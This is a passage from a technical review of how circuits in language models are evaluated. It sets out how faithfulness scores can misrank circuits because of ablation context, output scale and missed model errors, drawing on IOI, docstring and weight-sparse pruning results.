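The explanation is also incomplete for the resampling cases. Both the score and the held-out measure come from resampled runs, so the circuits face the same kind of altered context in each. The two measures can disagree only if they convert outputs into numbers differently or if the particular prompts and replacement activations matter. After restoring the signals, the researchers checked the score but did not remeasure the circuits' agreement with the model.

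Zero ablation gives clearer evidence that context matters. Switching from resample to zero ablation raised the misranking rate on the greater-than task from 4.4% to 53.4%, with the circuits and their held-out results unchanged. The two ablations therefore favour different circuits, but resampling does not necessarily favour the right ones, because it also changes the context.

Some evidence supports using held-out agreement under resampling as the criterion. The known InterpBench circuits agreed with their models on 97% to 100% of answers, and agreement generally fell as the researchers swapped more components. But the published docstring circuit agreed on only 34%, so on that task either the circuit or the test leaves out much of the behaviour.

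### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked f itself against a different criterion, which is how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model. They measured this separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. When the model is wrong, the circuit must give the same wrong answer. All six people who wrote the misranking study also worked on this paper, so it is not an independent replication.

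For IOI, f is calculated from the average logit difference, with the empty circuit scoring zero. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 test prompts. The circuits were tested on all the errors and on 10,000 of the prompts that the model got right. The results for Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep, are averages over the three circuits it produced.

| IOI circuit | Ablation | f | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
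|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| EAP-IG | Mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Published circuit | Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| EAP-IG | Resample | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | Resample | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Under resampling, the Edge Pruning circuits had an almost perfect f but reproduced only 17.6% of the errors, while the published circuit had a much lower f and reproduced 40.6%. EAP-IG and Edge Pruning both searched for circuits whose output distribution matched the model's, so their failures cannot be due to a search that rewards only correct answers.

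Errors hardly affect the average because they are rare. If the model's logit for the wrong name is 0.5 higher whenever it makes an error, and the circuit's logit for the right name is 0.5 higher on the same prompts, this difference of 1 logit on 0.9% of prompts changes the average by about 0.009 logits. With an endpoint gap of 3.5, f changes by less than 0.003. Overall agreement is almost as insensitive, since a circuit that reproduced every right answer and no errors would still agree with the model 99.1% of the time. The 100 held-out IOI prompts in the misranking study would contain about one error on average.

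The docstring model makes errors on 35% of prompts, so its errors affect overall agreement much more. The last column is calculated from Zhang and colleagues' results under mean ablation and the share of errors in their 10,000 test prompts.

| Docstring circuit | f | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 8 heads | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% | 62.5% |
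| ACDC, 52 edges | 0.990 | 74.8% | 37.2% | 61.5% |
| ACDC, 129 edges | 0.729 | 67.7% | 53.3% | 62.6% |
| EAP-IG, 500 edges | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% | 66.9% |

The circuit with the lowest f agrees with the model most often. The two circuits closest to 1 get their scores from a strong average preference for the correct argument, which the model itself often fails to choose. The circuits differ in size, and the published one consists of heads rather than edges, so the table is not a controlled test of ranking, unlike the comparisons of equal-sized circuits. But it shows that f can be close to 1 even when a circuit gives the model's answer on fewer than two-thirds of prompts.

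Some errors may be hard to reproduce simply because the model almost chose the other answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing errors with correct answers that the model preferred by a similarly small margin. For the published IOI circuit under mean ablation, agreement was still 94.9% on the matched correct answers and 14.8% on the errors. But on some multiple-choice science questions, matching removed most of the gap or reversed it. For Llama-3.1 8B with 2% of its edges, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% after matching, below the 54.9% on errors.

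Good averages over circuit sizes can hide the same problem. On an easier set of science questions, EAP-IG's circuits in Gemma-2 2B had a CPR of 0.99 and a CMD of 0.04. Even after matching, circuits with 5%, 10% and 20% of the edges agreed with the model 15 to 21 percentage points less often on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right.

The missing errors depend on identifiable parts of the model. The researchers searched for heads to add to the published IOI circuit, each at a particular token position. On a new set of 26,000 prompts, 63 additions raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. With similar random additions, agreement on errors reached at most 41.3%. The circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers, so average agreement across all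 prompts rose by only 0.12 percentage points.

Some of the added heads carry information about the object being given. In a prompt ending "gave a bone to", this information alters the signal that normally steers attention away from the repeated name, and the model picks the wrong person. When the researchers replaced the object information with that from a prompt about a snack, the extended circuit switched to the correct name on 107 of the 137 recovered errors. The published circuit omits these heads and still scores 0.956, although they help determine the model's output on such prompts.

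### Performing the task by another route

A circuit may give the right answer on every test prompt but work differently from the model. Weight-sparse transformers, which are trained to have only a small fraction of nonzero weights, provide clear examples. Pruning such a model means searching for a small set of nodes that still performs one task when every other node is ablated.

In one task, the model must continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name, and a pruned circuit of about 10 nodes is enough. When the task is changed so that the correct word is "is" after male names and "when" after female names, a pruned circuit of about 30 nodes reaches an accuracy above 95%. The model has no reason to have learned this rule, so the pruning has assembled a new behaviour from existing parts.

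A circuit for the ordinary task also works differently from the intact model. One attention head attends strongly to the name in the intact model but spreads its attention evenly over all positions in the pruned circuit. The head still works there because the nodes it reads respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

Such a shortcut can fail on new prompts. Another task uses sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the pronoun that follows must match the first name. If the two names always have opposite genders during pruning, a circuit can succeed by detecting the gender of the second name and producing the opposite pronoun. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when both names had the same gender, whereas the intact model gave it 0.81 on average.

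These searches show that a small circuit can perform well by means the model does not use, and that testing it on similar prompts may not reveal this. The searches minimised the loss on a task and did not use f, so they do not show how often circuits with a high f work this way.

### Three reasons for a wrong ranking

A faithfulness score can rank a worse circuit above a better one because of the output scale, the ablated context or a difference in target. Each of these causes can occur without the others.

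The output scale can change a ranking when each circuit is ahead on some prompts. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by counting how often the circuit outperforms the model, since no increasing change of scale can alter that count. A circuit passes their test if the result is compatible with a share between 40% and 60%. However, the test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that falls 0.01 logits short of the model on every prompt fails, while one that alternates between 5 logits above and 5 logits below it passes. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed this test, as did published docstring and induction circuits.

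The ablated context matters when the replacement activations change the circuits' own outputs. Changing the output scale cannot undo this. In weight-sparse models, for example, pruning shrinks the vector that enters the final normalisation, and the normalisation then scales up what remains. When researchers hold the normalisation at its values from the intact model, pruning needs much larger circuits to reach the same loss.

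The score and the criterion can disagree because they have different targets. Suppose the model has a logit difference of 4 on each of ten prompts and the lower baseline is 0. Circuit A has a logit difference of 0.1 on every prompt. Circuit B has 4 on nine prompts and −0.1 on the tenth. A gives the model's answer on every prompt but has an f of 0.03, while B gives it on 90% of prompts and has an f of 0.90. The score therefore ranks B higher. Held-out agreement would count this as a misranking, yet B's logit difference is much closer to the model's on nine prompts and almost as close as A's on the tenth. Whether the ranking is wrong depends on whether the circuit should reproduce the model's answers or the size of its logit differences.

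None of these studies isolates the effect of the output scale. An experiment could do so by running each circuit once under a single ablation and saving d, the logit difference between the right answer and one fixed wrong answer, for every prompt. Researchers would then calculate f repeatedly from the same saved outputs, after converting each d to

tanh(d / 2T)

for different values of T. With T = 1, this is the probability difference when only two answers are possible. As T increases, the curve becomes straighter and the rankings approach those of the logit difference. As T approaches 0, every positive d becomes 1 and every negative d becomes −1, so the rankings depend only on the number of right answers. The circuits, prompts, answers and replacement activations would all stay the same, so only the scale could change the ranking.

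The criterion for the better circuit would have to be independent of T. Held-out agreement would favour small values of T, because it also counts answers. InterpBench is an alternative because its circuits are known, so researchers could rank equal-sized circuits by how much of the true mechanism they keep. Its models probably lack interaction, which would help by limiting the effect of the context. Researchers could then repeat the experiment in GPT-2 and compare the effect of changing T with the effect of changing the ablation at a fixed T.
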